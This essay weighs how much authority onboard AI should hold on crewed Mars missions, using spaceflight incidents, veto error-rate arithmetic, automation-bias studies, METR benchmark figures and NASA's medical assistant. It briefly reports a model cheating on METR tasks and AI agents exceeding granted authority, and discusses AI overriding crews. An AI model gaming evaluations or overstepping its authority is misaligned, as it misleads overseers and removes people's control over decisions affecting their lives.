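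The automatic shutdown was correct, even though the loose plug had triggered it. Spaceline's *Gemini 6A Fact Sheet* explains that the engine was already losing thrust because someone had left a dust cap inside, which would have caused a shutdown anyway. An accelerometer could also have detected the lack of motion that Schirra felt. Gemini VI is therefore better evidence against a rule that relies on one clock than against automation in general.

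A fixed sequence went badly wrong on an uncrewed Mercury flight in November 1960. The Redstone rocket rose about 10 centimetres, shut down and settled back on the pad. The capsule's automatic system then released the escape rocket and deployed the parachutes as though the flight had gone normally, whereas a pilot would have known at once that the launch had failed.

During the Apollo 11 landing, the crew and mission control had to decide whether to trust a computer that was reporting trouble. About five minutes into the final descent, about 10 kilometres up, it displayed alarm code 1202. A radar not needed for the landing was sending it spurious signals, which took up roughly 13 per cent of its processing time. The computer ran out of room for waiting jobs, so it restarted, dropped the less important ones and continued to guide the lander.

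During the Apollo 11 landing, Neil Armstrong asked Houston what an alarm code meant. Within about half a minute, the guidance officer Steve Bales, advised by the engineer Jack Garman, told the crew to continue. Four more alarms followed, and controllers gave the same answer each time. In a rehearsal shortly before the flight, Bales had called for an abort over a similar alarm that did not require one. Controllers had then written down which alarms were dangerous, and Garman had the list in front of him during the landing.

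The decision saved the landing, but it depended on a radio delay of less than three seconds. On a Mars lander, the crew would need that list aboard, and software could check it faster than they could. Even in the "manual" landing that followed, the computer controlled the engine's thrust while Armstrong chose the lander's tilt and rate of descent.

Boeing's Starliner is a stronger example because no prepared response fitted the fault. On 6 June 2024, the capsule was carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the ISS on its first crewed flight. Its service module has 28 small thrusters in four clusters. In *Starliner's flight to the space station was far wilder*, Berger reconstructs the approach from interviews with both astronauts.

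1. Two thrusters dropped out as the capsule approached. Wilmore took manual control about 260 metres from the station.
2. A third thruster failed, and then a fourth. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the controls felt sluggish.
3. The flight rules required the crew to leave, but flight directors were waiving them. Wilmore doubted that the capsule could get back to Earth safely.
4. Mission Control asked Wilmore to take his hands off the controls, then overrode the flight computer and fired the thrusters that it had turned off. Two came back.
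5. A fifth thruster failed. A second round of resets recovered all but one.
6. Wilmore reluctantly returned control to the automatic system, which docked the capsule.

The capsule's own FDIR software had shut off all five thrusters. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that NASA's investigators concluded manual piloting had not specifically contributed to this. The investigators also judged that backing away or returning to Earth at once could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in more danger, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). A system that strictly enforced the flight rules might therefore have made the most dangerous choice. Williams also worried that the software would automatically abort the approach if the capsule's nose drifted too far from the station.

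But most of the expertise that saved the docking was in Houston. Wilmore kept the capsule under control while specialists who knew its thrusters worked out what to do and sent commands with almost no delay. A Mars crew would need the authority to reset thrusters itself and enough data to know when that was safe. It would also need practice. Wilmore had spent Saturday mornings in a simulator with the rendezvous officer, though they had never tried losing four thrusters that pushed in the same direction.

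Early accounts can also make such an incident seem less serious than it was. A month after the docking, Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) reported that Wilmore had found the handling impressive even with five thrusters offline. NASA has since classified the flight in its most serious category of mishap.

### The Mir collision

Human control can also cause an emergency. On 25 June 1997, the cosmonaut Vasily Tsibliyev was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the Russian space station Mir by remote control. Russian managers hoped manual docking could replace an expensive automatic system. They had switched off the radar that measured the ship's distance and speed because they suspected it had disturbed the television picture during a failed attempt in March.

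Tsibliyev had to judge the approach from the picture alone, and Mir was hard to make out against the clouds. By the time his crewmates saw the ship through a window, it was coming in too fast. He braked, but the seven-tonne ship hit the Spektr module at about three metres per second and punctured it.

Russian officials at first blamed Tsibliyev. Later analyses gave more weight to the missing distance readings, his fatigue and his lack of recent practice. A Mars crew that has to take over from a failed automatic system could face a similar problem, because the same fault may remove the data a pilot needs.

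The accident also shows how useful people can be in a situation Mir's designers had not planned for. Air was escaping from Spektr, and cables kept the hatch between it and the rest of the station from closing. Aleksandr Lazutkin and the NASA astronaut Michael Foale disconnected or cut the cables and sealed the module off. Mir had lost much of its power and was turning slowly. Foale held up his thumb against the stars to estimate how fast, which helped the crew and ground controllers steady the station.

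### Crews working under delay

If crews are to keep the decision, it matters how well they decide when Earth's advice arrives late. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, reviewed 22 papers that reported 32 separate cases. In 28 of these, the one-way delay was within the review's range for a Mars mission, 30 seconds to 22 minutes. But only four papers tested problem-solving under such a delay, and all four used only a five-minute delay.

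In 2012, NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project ran one of the most relevant tests, in a mock deep-space habitat in Houston. Crews and flight controllers dealt with routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies under communication delays of a few seconds, 50 seconds and 300 seconds. They worked through each scenario both with methods like those used on the ISS and with better procedure displays, warning software and text messages.

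When the delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose with the ISS methods but stayed level or fell with the new tools. This suggests that crews can take over much of the ground controllers' work if they have the right tools. However, workload is an imperfect guide to safety, because a crew may feel comfortable while making the wrong diagnosis.

The project also ran tests on the ISS between 2014 and 2016. Astronauts managed a water-quality analyser and some laptops largely without flight controllers, but neither system was critical to their survival.

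In a separate study on the ISS, Natalie Kintz and colleagues (2016) compared tasks that three astronauts and 18 support staff did with and without a 50-second one-way communication delay. The delay made communication worse and increased frustration. The astronauts reported the most trouble with tasks that required a lot of communication with the ground or gave the crew little freedom to decide. This is a reason to move decisions from the ground to the spacecraft, although three astronauts are too few to show how most crews would react.

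Habitat simulations last longer but reveal less about emergencies. In Mars-500, six men spent 520 days in a sealed habitat in Moscow, with a communication delay that varied from 8 to 736 seconds. They reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. A crew that distrusts mission control may be slow to ask for help, even when there is time for an answer.

Lindsay Larson and colleagues (2019) studied crews in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston. As the missions went on, the crews got better at hands-on tasks that required coordination but worse at tasks that required them to think together. If the same happened on a three-year voyage, the crew members might lose some of the inventiveness that is the main reason for leaving the decision to them.

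### When a veto helps

A common compromise, in keeping with the crew override in NASA's human-rating rules, is to let the AI choose and give the crew a veto. Whether this makes the crew safer depends on three probabilities:

- a, the chance that the AI is wrong;
- d, the chance that the crew corrects a wrong output;
- f, the chance that the crew replaces a right output with a wrong one.

A wrong decision can come about in two ways. The AI may err without the crew correcting it, which happens with probability a(1 − d), or the AI may be right and the crew may overrule it, which happens with probability (1 − a)f. The overall error rate with a veto is therefore

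E = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose that the crew corrects 60 per cent of wrong outputs and spoils 5 per cent of right ones.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Wrong decisions per 1,000 without a veto | Wrong decisions per 1,000 with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 |
| 7.7% | 77 | 77 |
| 2% | 20 | 57 |

The veto reduces errors only when the AI's own error rate, a, is high enough. The error rates with and without the veto are equal when a = f/(d + f), which is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7 per cent. Below that, the veto adds errors, because the AI makes so few mistakes that the crew's unnecessary corrections outnumber its useful ones.

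This result weakens the case for human authority less than it seems to, because the formula counts all errors equally. Suppose an uncorrected AI error is ten times as harmful as a mistaken veto, perhaps because the AI might vent a module while the crew would only wait too long. The break-even point then falls from 7.7 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. If the mistaken veto is more harmful, it rises.

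Waiting for approval can remove the benefit of a veto. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the wait makes any action useless, the error rate for the poor AI becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.12, or 20.8 per cent, which is slightly worse than having no veto. An AI that acts unless someone stops it avoids the wait, but the crew then has to catch the error before the damage is done.

The formula also treats d and f as fixed, but both depend on the situation. A failed sensor can mislead the crew and the AI in the same way, so the crew may miss the errors that matter most. A sick or exhausted crew will probably correct fewer errors than a rested one. People may check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right, so d may fall as the AI improves. The formula also covers only error rates, so it leaves out the crew's right to decide about its own survival.

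### Automation bias and loss of skill

Experiments suggest that d can be much lower than 60 per cent. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, and gave some of them a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it, who could see the same events on their instruments, missed 3 per cent. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

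If d is 35 per cent, as that last result implies, and f remains 5 per cent, the break-even error rate rises to 12.5 per cent, so the veto would be worthwhile only for a fairly unreliable AI.

Professional training does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Pilots might check more carefully in a real aircraft, where lives are at risk, but they would also be under more stress.

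A second person may not help much either. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the computer had not reported and to follow its bad advice. Four astronauts therefore may not provide four independent checks.

People who rarely do a task without the machine may also lose the skill they need to overrule it. Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. A Mars crew would mainly have to diagnose faults and plan a response, so losing these thinking skills would be more serious than losing some skill at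 manual flying.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills may fade quickly after people start using AI. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study, published in 2025, was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. Trials comparing doctors with and without AI have had mixed results.

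Spaceflight itself impairs manual control. Steven Moore and colleagues (2019) found that astronauts who had just returned from about six months on the ISS were markedly worse at operating a simulated vehicle, though they recovered within days. A crew arriving at Mars might have to land before recovering. Anderson cites a study at NASA's Johnson Space Center that is measuring how spaceflight affects a crew's ability to take over a simulated lunar landing.

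Defenders of human authority reply that training and better interfaces can raise d and lower f, and some evidence supports this. Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed its faults. Students who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still did not check enough. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and Mosier found that warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at spotting problems that the computer had missed.

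The explanations that astronauts want may be less useful than they expect. In tests with members of the public, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) were more successful at reducing overreliance with designs that made people think first, for example by giving their own answer before they saw the AI's, but people liked these designs least. A Mars crew could practise with such a system for years before launch and maintain its skills with simulated failures during the voyage.

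If this work raised d to 80 per cent and cut f to 2 per cent, the break-even error rate would fall to about 2.4 per cent. The crew would still be safer without a veto over decisions that the AI gets wrong less often than that, unless the AI's errors are much more harmful than the crew's.

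## The view that AI should decide when it judges better than the crew

The third view is that if a crew can be safer without a veto over a very reliable AI, perhaps the better judge should always decide, even when there is time to ask a person. Unlike the case for automatic aborts, which rests on speed, this view rests on judgement, so it also covers slow decisions, such as which illness to treat or whether to skip a landing.

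### Four people in place of a hospital and a control centre

Four astronauts cannot have the combined expertise of a hospital and a control centre. The crew medical officer, who may not be a physician, has to cover every medical specialty with limited training time before launch. Software can store the manuals, fault reports and medical literature, and can monitor every sensor while the crew sleeps.

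Suppose tests showed that crews chose a fatal response in 10 of every 100 emergencies of some kind, and the AI in 4. Insisting on human judgement would then lead to the deaths of six more crews in every 100 such emergencies. Defenders of human authority can appeal to the crew's right to decide about its own survival, but astronauts might use that right to choose the better judge, as one of Anderson's respondents seemed inclined to do.

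Few writers on Mars missions endorse full delegation. In *Exploration on autopilot*, written for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, Stahl (2025) comes close by imagining AI "in the captain's chair" on voyages to other stars. But Stahl also writes that AI will not replace human crews, and that it is hard to trust because its workings are often opaque and it must handle more conditions than can easily be tested. Stahl's best example of a machine in command is DART, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft that steered itself into an asteroid in 2022, as it was designed to do.

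An appendix to the US National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) forecasts hardware that such a system might run on: compact processors that perform a quadrillion calculations a second, and specialised chips that run large language models (LLMs) locally. An LLM is a neural network trained on text that answers questions and, with suitable software around it, can plan and use tools. The model would have to run aboard, because one in a data centre on Earth would have the same communication delay as Mission Control. The Academies think radiation-hardened versions of the chips are likely to become feasible with enough investment.

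They also expect LLMs to take in all of humanity's digital knowledge soon. That is ambitious, and some of what a flight controller knows about an ageing pump may not be written down. AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal, could give astronauts a "virtual team of support personnel" for work such as health monitoring, predictive maintenance and mission planning. The appendix does not discuss whether these agents could act against the crew's wishes.

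The Academies' report does include a warning that counts against giving AI systems too much control. Engineers grade a technology's maturity by its readiness level, from a basic idea to equipment proven in flight. On another planet, a learned system may meet conditions absent from its training data, and its effective readiness may then drop to an earlier level. The Academies add that only certain types of system are likely to regress in this way, and that the ability to adapt can also make a system more robust.

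### Sending machines in place of people

*'Artificial super astronauts'* (David, 2025) reports the more radical view of Pascal Lee, a planetary scientist at the SETI Institute, who expects androids with human mobility and general intelligence to fly as crew members. They would need few supplies and could work outside without a life-support system. Lee suggests that later versions would be better than people at every part of space exploration.

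Lee still thinks people will go to Mars. BGR's *NASA Wants To Send AI Astronauts To Colonize Mars* credits the plan to NASA in its headline, but the article describes a talk by Lee and presents his machines as pioneers for a human settlement that would take a century. *Why space colonization will be fully automated* (2019), by the philosopher Konrad Szocik, Riccardo Campa and Martin Braddock, goes further and argues that machines would settle space without people.

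If nobody is aboard, a bad decision can destroy a spacecraft but cannot kill a crew. The proposal therefore avoids the question of who should decide for astronauts, and it does not help an agency that still wants to send four people determine how much authority to give their computer. Lee's mixed crews would raise the question again, since somebody would have to settle whether the android gives orders or takes them. Sending machines first would have one practical benefit for a later crew, because each uncrewed landing would supply some of the flight data that designers of automatic landing systems lack.

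### What AI could do in late 2026

The best-known measure of general AI ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, runs an AI agent on it six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. Both horizons are measured in the time a human expert needs, not the time an AI can work alone.

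Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model and developer | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
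| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50 per cent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 per cent horizon. The intervals overlap too much to tell which model is better, but the reversed order shows that ranking models by what they can do half the time may not identify the most reliable one.

A crew would need a system that succeeds far more than 80 per cent of the time. At the ISS rate, a three-year mission would have an average of 5.1 urgent incidents. If a system mishandles each one independently with probability q, its chance of handling them all correctly is e^(−5.1q). This chance is 8 per cent for a system that succeeds half the time, 36 per cent for one that succeeds four times in five, and 95 per cent for one that succeeds 99 times in 100. Not every mistake would kill someone, and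 METR's tasks are not spacecraft emergencies, so these figures indicate how reliable a system would have to be and are not a forecast of how today's models would perform.

METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A rough idea comes from extending the fitted curve, which has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

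where P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons in the table give a k of about 0.59, and the curve reaches 99 per cent at tasks of about 20 seconds. For the early Mythos Preview, it does so at about three and a half minutes. The true values could be very different. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which METR's curve does not allow for. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is right that a 50 per cent bar does not address reliability.

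However, these horizons are growing quickly. On METR's current fit, the 50 per cent horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability. At that pace, the 80 per cent horizon would grow tenfold in about 14 months. A crew that leaves in the 2030s would fly with much newer systems, so today's scores are weak evidence of what those systems will be able to do.

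METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, including the 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, because its test suite has too few tasks of that length. It also does not endorse its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. That model's 50 per cent horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

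*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Automatic scoring works well for coding and mathematics, but an astronaut choosing between two poor options may not learn for weeks which was right.

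AI also performs worse on ordinary work than the benchmarks imply. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times longer, partly because METR times outsiders, and specialists may do their own work up to ten times faster.

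### From a better average to authority over a life

To get from "the AI scores better" to "the AI should decide", the argument needs four premises.

1. **Better on average:** the AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than the crew across a whole class of decisions.
2. **Better in this case:** it also judges better in the emergency the crew is facing.
3. **Known to be better:** people have good evidence for this before they give up the decision.
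4. **Fit to hold authority:** the AI keeps within its limits, and the people at risk have accepted its role.

General benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI judges better than the crew even on average. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of how its benchmark tasks differ from real ones. None involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few are "punishing". An oxygen leak on the way to Mars would combine all three features, with four people involved, a limited supply of air, and mistakes that nobody can undo.

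A good average can also hide a kind of problem that the AI always gets wrong. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Mixed results matter in an emergency because the crew may get only one attempt. Newer models are more capable but still uneven. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a data-analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

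In a hypothetical set of 1,000 emergencies, 900 resemble the AI's training data and 100 do not. The AI is wrong in 4 per cent of the familiar emergencies and 80 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while the crew is wrong in 15 per cent and 50 per cent respectively.

| Who decides | Wrong in familiar cases | Wrong in unfamiliar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 135 | 50 | 185 |
| AI | 36 | 80 | 116 |
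| AI in familiar cases, crew in the others | 36 | 50 | 86 |

Splitting the decisions gives the best result, but only if somebody can recognise an unfamiliar case when it comes. If nobody can, the average is the best guide, and in this example the AI should decide everything, which strongly supports this view. But the average depends on how many of the emergencies are unfamiliar. Once these make up more than about 27 per cent of the total, the crew makes fewer mistakes than the AI, and nobody knows what the share will be on the first voyage to Mars.

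Knowing that an AI judges better than the crew therefore requires testing it on the ship's own systems, with the faults and illnesses the crew might face. A high score in software engineering cannot replace those tests.

An AI that judges better than the crew may still be unfit to hold authority, because it could exceed the authority people gave it, as some AI agents have. Better judgement alone also does not confer a right to command. A surgeon may know best but must still accept a competent patient's refusal. The crew could partly meet this objection by agreeing before launch to let the AI make certain decisions, provided they knew how reliable it was and could refuse the agreement without losing their places on the mission.

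### How good is the human alternative?

People who favour delegation can reply that nobody tests human judgement this strictly. METR bases its task times on people's successful attempts, so a time horizon does not show how often the experts failed. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite. The review by Parisi and colleagues found even less evidence about crews working without prompt help from Earth.

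The reply is fair. A crew that could handle only 80 per cent of urgent incidents alone would also have a 36 per cent chance of getting through the voyage without mishandling one, and no agency has published crews' actual success rate. Without that figure, neither the AI nor the crew is known to be better.

The AI should also be compared with a crew that has its advice, since a Mars crew would have that advice whether or not the software had authority. The AI may outperform an advised crew more easily than one would expect. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. A useful trial would give the same simulated emergencies, data and time limit to a crew with advice and to the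 AI alone.

### When nobody aboard can decide

The case for delegation is much stronger if the crew cannot act. Smoke, a loss of pressure or an infection could disable everyone at once. While two of the four crew members are down on Mars, an accident that disabled the other two would leave nobody able to run the ship in orbit. The AI's action then only has to be better than doing nothing, rather than better than what a person would do.

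In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus, and its pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot could have flown a descent to breathable air, but it had no authority to start one itself. It held its programmed course until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died.

Some small aircraft now carry Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport and land if the pilot stops responding. In December 2025 it took over automatically when an aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still conscious, but they let it land. Autoland had responded to the pressure loss without establishing that either pilot was incapacitated. This did no harm because the pilots could have switched it off.

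Partial incapacity is harder to handle. People short of oxygen can feel well while their judgement fails, so a confused astronaut may insist on keeping control. But an AI that assesses the crew's competence itself might treat disagreement with its advice as a symptom. Designers could avoid this by using objective triggers that the crew has agreed to in advance, such as a carbon dioxide reading above a set limit together with no answer to repeated alarms. The AI would return control when an astronaut responded and passed a simple check.

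Controllers on Earth can still supply human judgement if the emergency develops slowly enough. If the crew is disabled and a reply takes Buckland's 55 minutes, the software might only need to close a hatch, keep the air breathable and keep the antenna pointed at Earth until controllers could take over. During the two or three weeks of solar conjunction, it would have to operate without them for longer, and might have to make a choice that its designers had meant to leave to people.

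## Whether onboard AI can diagnose and treat a sick astronaut

On 7 January 2026, the NASA astronaut Mike Fincke was having dinner on the ISS when he suddenly lost the ability to speak. He felt no pain, and his speech returned after about 20 minutes. His six crewmates saw something was wrong and immediately called doctors on Earth, according to Lehmann, in *Astronaut's Sudden Loss of Speech Prompted NASA’s First ISS Medical Evacuation*. Fincke later told reporters that the station's ultrasound machine had helped, but it could not show what had happened. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the next day that the station lacked the means to diagnose and treat the condition properly, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

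Fincke and the three others who flew up with him undocked on 14 January and splashed down off California on the 15th, according to Scientific American. In a statement published by NASA, he called the return a carefully coordinated plan to reach better medical imaging, not an emergency. 星島日報 reported in *離奇失語 NASA太空人芬克退役* (2026) that doctors had ruled out a heart attack and a stroke but still had not found the cause when he retired in August.

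If he had fallen ill on the way to Mars, the first advice from Earth would have arrived about half an hour after he recovered, based on Buckland and colleagues' 55-minute timeline. Until then, the crew would have had to consider a stroke, a seizure and contaminated cabin air without help. If his speech had not returned, stroke would have been the most urgent concern. A clot-dissolving drug can limit the damage from a stroke caused by a clot if the patient gets it within about four and a half hours. But bleeding causes roughly one in eight strokes in the United States, and the drug can kill those patients, so doctors scan the brain first. Earth would have time to reply to a Mars crew within that window, but without a scanner aboard, neither the doctors nor the best medical AI could tell a clot from a bleed.

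NASA estimates that serious medical incidents happen about once every three years, according to Infobae's *El episodio médico sin precedentes que obligó a la NASA a evacuar* (2026). If that rate applies to a station crew of seven and the risk is proportional to crew size, four astronauts on a three-year voyage would have a 44 per cent chance of at least one incident. The estimate may be high, because it implies about eight incidents in the station's first 25 years of continuous occupation, and there were no medical evacuations in that time.

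### How an onboard medical assistant works

NASA calls treating a crew without live advice, resupply or evacuation "Earth-independent medical operations." *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into pre-mission planning, medical decisions, supply management and management of the crew's workload. It also sets out a scale of independence for the crew medical officer. At the most independent level, during a communications blackout, Mission Control knows nothing of the case, and the medical officer decides alone and takes responsibility. NASA's plan therefore moves authority from the ground to a crew member advised by software.

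The software is a clinical decision support system, which suggests diagnoses, examinations or treatments to a human carer. NASA's version, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, uses large language models.

1. It takes in the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, ultrasound images and the medical officer's notes. It can also use readings of cabin air, water, radiation, exercise and nutrition. These could matter a great deal in a case like Fincke's, because a rise in carbon dioxide would point to the ship and away from the patient's brain.
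2. It looks up relevant passages in medical sources. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology*, lists NASA's own library of evidence on illness in space and describes an agreement to use UpToDate, a reference work that many hospital doctors consult.
3. Several AI agents divide the task. In Garcia and colleagues' design, one acts as manager and others cover nursing, laboratory work, imaging and drugs.
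4. The medical officer receives questions to ask, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan of care, and decides what to do.

The whole system has to run aboard, with the reference library and the patient's records stored there too. Garcia and colleagues switched from a model with 70 billion parameters to one with 24 billion, parameters being the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the larger model needs 140 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 48. The graphics processor in their portable computer, an Nvidia A100, has at most 80 gigabytes. Engineers can compress a large model to fit, but this may make it less accurate. A ship's assistant will probably lag behind the best models on Earth, although the models that fit on small computers are improving too.

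### What the 88 per cent measures

*Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figures for the assistant. Medical schools use this kind of examination to test students on simulated patients, and examiners mark each performance against a fixed list. In this study, a volunteer played the crew medical officer and worked through three cases with the assistant, which was based on Meta's Llama 3.1. The assessors were an anaesthetist, a gynaecologist and an internist who is also an astronaut. They gave the assistant 88 per cent for an ankle injury, 80 per cent for ear pain and 74 per cent for flank pain, which can indicate a kidney stone.

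These figures are closer to exam marks than to diagnostic accuracy, because the assessors scored the history-taking, examination, reasoning and treatment plan as well as the diagnosis. Press reports, including Jacobs's *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*, called them diagnostic accuracy. The assistant scored 74 per cent for flank pain, but it could have named the right disease and lost marks on the treatment, so the score does not mean that it would miss 26 kidney stones in 100. Nelson and colleagues report in their abstract that the assistant scored lower on treatment than on diagnosis. It also had more trouble with complex cases.

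Three cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even if the assistant had diagnosed all three correctly, its true accuracy could be as low as 37 per cent, because an assistant that accurate would still get all three right about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The assessors' marks correlated strongly, at 0.74 to 0.99, but correlation only measures whether they ranked performances alike, and three assessors could agree closely about a test that is too easy. Garcia and colleagues, who give the range as 77 to 88 per cent, conclude that modest-sized models answer accurately and without hallucinations (invented facts). A test of this size cannot support that conclusion for the hundreds of conditions a crew might face.

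The examination also had no group of medical officers working without the assistant, so we can't tell from it whether a crew would do better with the assistant. Nelson and colleagues place the examination one step below treating patients in practice, on a scale that starts with knowing facts.

### Local models and a robot with a medical bag

Tarre (2026), in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, reported in June that the project had moved off the cloud and that NASA was testing a version that needs no link to Earth. According to Red Hat, whose software runs the assistant's models, this version runs on a ground copy of a computer already aboard the ISS, and one of the models interprets images. The team plans to show the assistant to NASA's leadership before any flight to the station.

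Le also describes a simulated space mission in which AI guided the use of a hand-held ultrasound device and gave diagnostic support in real time. This is useful progress because the software cannot interpret a scan unless the medical officer gets a clear image. The demonstration did not compare the AI's guidance with a trained operator's.

In the autumn, Google and NASA presented a robot that could carry equipment, tidy tools and help with simple medical tasks. Its developers have tried about 15 compact computers to find one that can run the robot locally, according to 24tv.ua's *NASA привлекает Google к разработке нового робота, который будет помогать астронавтам*. Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026) mentions taking vital signs and basic ultrasound scans among the robot's possible duties.

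TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* reports that in the first laboratory trials, the robot found and moved a medical bag 85 per cent of the time. If it fails, an astronaut can fetch the bag and lose a minute or two, but the same success rate would be unacceptable for placing a needle. Google plans to have the robot bring and position the ultrasound equipment, not place needles. The medical officer would read the images and choose the treatment.

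### What trials on Earth have found

Much larger trials on Earth have tested newer medical AI against doctors. Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025) at Google gave 20 doctors 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. The doctors' lists included the right answer in 34 per cent of cases when they worked unaided, 44 per cent when they could search the internet and 52 per cent when they could also question Google's model. The model's own lists included it in 59 per cent of cases.

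Treatment is a harder test because several choices may be reasonable. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, almost the same as GPT-4 alone, but took about two minutes longer per case. In both this trial and McDuff's, AI helped doctors, but there was no evidence that doctors improved much on the AI's own answers to written cases.

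Harsha Nori and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft reported a more extreme result. They turned 304 journal cases into exercises in which the doctor or the AI had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Microsoft's system diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of cases correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. The doctors could not consult books, colleagues or the internet, which makes the gap look wider than it would be in a clinic. The AI could also order any test a large hospital offers, so its score would fall on a ship with hardly any of them.

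Real emergencies are messier than published cases. Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the records of nearly 80 patients at a Boston emergency department and asked for a diagnosis at several points in each patient's care. With only the information available on arrival, the model was right or very close about two-thirds of the time, and each doctor about half the time. This is probably the best evidence that AI can reason well from the sparse facts a crew would have. But a nurse had already examined each patient and recorded the important findings, and the AI did not treat any patients.

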